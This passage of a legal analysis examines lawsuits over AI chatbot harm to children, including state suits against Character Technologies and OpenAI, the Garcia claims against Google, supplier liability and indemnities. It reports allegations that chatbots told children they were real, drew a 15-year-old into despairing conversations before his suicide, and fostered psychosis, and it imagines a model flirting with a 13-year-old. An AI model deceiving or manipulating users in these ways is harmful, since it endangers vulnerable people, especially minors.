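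### How states treat what a company leaves out

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first state suit over chatbot harm to children, though Utah's earlier suit against Snap included the My AI chatbot among many other complaints.

Consumer-protection law covers omissions as well as false statements. Kentucky alleges that the company described its service as safe and suitable for minors but did not disclose that its chatbots might assure children that they were real. The state also objects to characters labelled as psychologists and doctors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who advise companies facing such investigations. The omission matters because it leaves parents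 who read that the app is suitable for minors with a false impression, which a warning about factual errors wouldn't correct.

Kentucky wants civil penalties, a permanent injunction and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct. In cases like this, a state can usually win penalties by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death, which is the hardest question in the families' cases. But Kentucky still has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, and so far it has only made allegations.

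In October 2026 eight states made similar claims against OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. *McCuskey, other AGs sue OpenAI for deceiving about safety* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that West Virginia accuses the company of endangering children and deceiving parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press) reports that the states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". Advertising these protections carries some risk, because a state can test whether each one works as claimed. A state might use evidence such as the failed parental alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

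Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families also suing OpenAI, announced three more cases that month. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into months of philosophical conversation and convinced him that life was suffering. If so, the warning "Check important info" would not have helped him, because there was no fact to check. The other two plaintiffs say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The lawyers expect all three cases to join a group of product liability suits in San Francisco.

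These suits won't show how courts would divide liability between an operator and its supplier, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own models and Character Technologies also built its own model.

### When a supplier counts as a component maker

If a car's brakes fail, an injured driver may be able to sue the brake maker as well as the carmaker. Under Florida law, which Conway applied in Garcia's case, the driver can do this by showing that the brakes were defective and caused the injury. The driver can also show that the brake maker took a substantial part in integrating the brakes into the car, and that the integration made the car defective and caused the injury.

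Garcia's claim against Google relied on the company's unusual ties to Character.AI. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the language model LaMDA as Google engineers. Google declined to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November. Garcia alleges that Google's engineers first built the model behind Character.AI while still at Google, and that Google later provided specialised computing without which the app could not have existed.

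Conway reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology and had been closely involved in running the model, which was enough for the claim to proceed. Conway contrasted these allegations with an earlier case, in which designing a car seat with the carmaker did not count as taking a substantial part in integrating it into the car.

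Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Garcia would have to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Carelessness or a routine service available to everyone wouldn't be enough. Conway thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew, and that the computing services, as Garcia described them, were tailored to Character Technologies.

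Google denied all this. A spokesperson said that the two companies were separate and that Google had not made or run any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic because it meant that Google could be liable for supplying the underlying technology. No court went on to decide whether Google was liable. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement doesn't establish fault or set a precedent.

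### How an ordinary API licence differs

Google's relationship with Character.AI was very different from OpenAI's with Snap.

| | Google and Character.AI, as Garcia alleged | An ordinary API licence |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Google's engineers built an early version, then left to found the company | The supplier trains the model and runs it for every reply |
| The licence | Character Technologies licensed its model to Google in 2024 | The supplier licenses its model to the operator |
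| Services | Computing tailored to one customer | Much the same interface for every customer |
| Other ties | A $2.7 billion deal, after which Google rehired the founders | Payment for use |
| Knowledge of danger | Google's research on its own earlier model | The supplier's tests, its monitoring and outside complaints |

A claim against an API supplier would be easier than Garcia's in one respect. Garcia had to argue about where a model came from, but OpenAI clearly supplies a working part of My AI when its servers generate the replies.

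It would be harder to show that the model itself is a defective part. A supplier could compare it to an engine that is safe in a car but dangerous in a child's go-kart, and blame the company that put it there. That defence is fairly strong if the operator gave the model no information about its users' ages, but weaker if the model flirts with someone who has just said she is 13, because any product needs a model that handles this properly. A court would need the system prompt, the filter settings and the text that reached the model to decide whether the fault lay with the model or with how the operator used it. A family could obtain this evidence only through the lawsuit.

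The second route would also be difficult for a plaintiff, because a supplier that offers everyone the same API takes little part in designing any one product. That might change if the supplier helped a large customer write its system prompt or tune the model for teenagers. Such help would probably make the product safer, so it would be a pity if fear of liability discouraged suppliers from offering it.

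A claim that a supplier aided wrongdoing depends on what the supplier actually knew. OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear within days of learning what the toy had told researchers. If it had kept supplying the toymaker for another six months, the parents of an injured child would have had a much stronger case. But a supplier that never looks at its traffic may never learn enough to be liable, which gives suppliers a reason not to look. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what a careful supplier would have noticed, as they do in ordinary negligence cases.

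Suppliers can also point to their own warnings, such as the caution about GPT-4 that Utah cites against Snap. A large technology company is more likely than a teenager to read and understand a warning, so a warning to the company should count for more in court. West Virginia has sued OpenAI and Snap separately, each over its own product.

European law will soon be clearer on supplier liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, treats software as a product and holds the maker of a defective component liable to injured consumers alongside the maker of the finished product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to show that the model was defective.

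### What an indemnity can shift

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from certain claims. In standard API terms, the supplier often promises to cover customers against copyright claims over its model, and the customer promises to cover the supplier against claims arising from the customer's own app. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

Suppose a court orders an operator to pay a family $4 million and the supplier to pay $1 million. If the operator has given the supplier a full indemnity, a promise to cover what the supplier owes, the operator pays all $5 million. The family's rights don't change, because it never signed the contract between the companies and its claims depend on what each of them did. If the operator goes bankrupt, the supplier has to pay the family its $1 million itself. An indemnity from a toymaker with twelve employees may therefore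 be worth very little to OpenAI.

Courts are often reluctant to let a company shift the cost of its own deliberate wrongdoing to someone else, and an injunction to redesign an app binds the company that runs it, no matter who pays the legal bills. An operator may also try to limit users' claims through its terms of service, which are a separate contract. But American law usually lets minors cancel contracts they have signed, so these terms are least reliable against minors, the users most likely to bring these cases.
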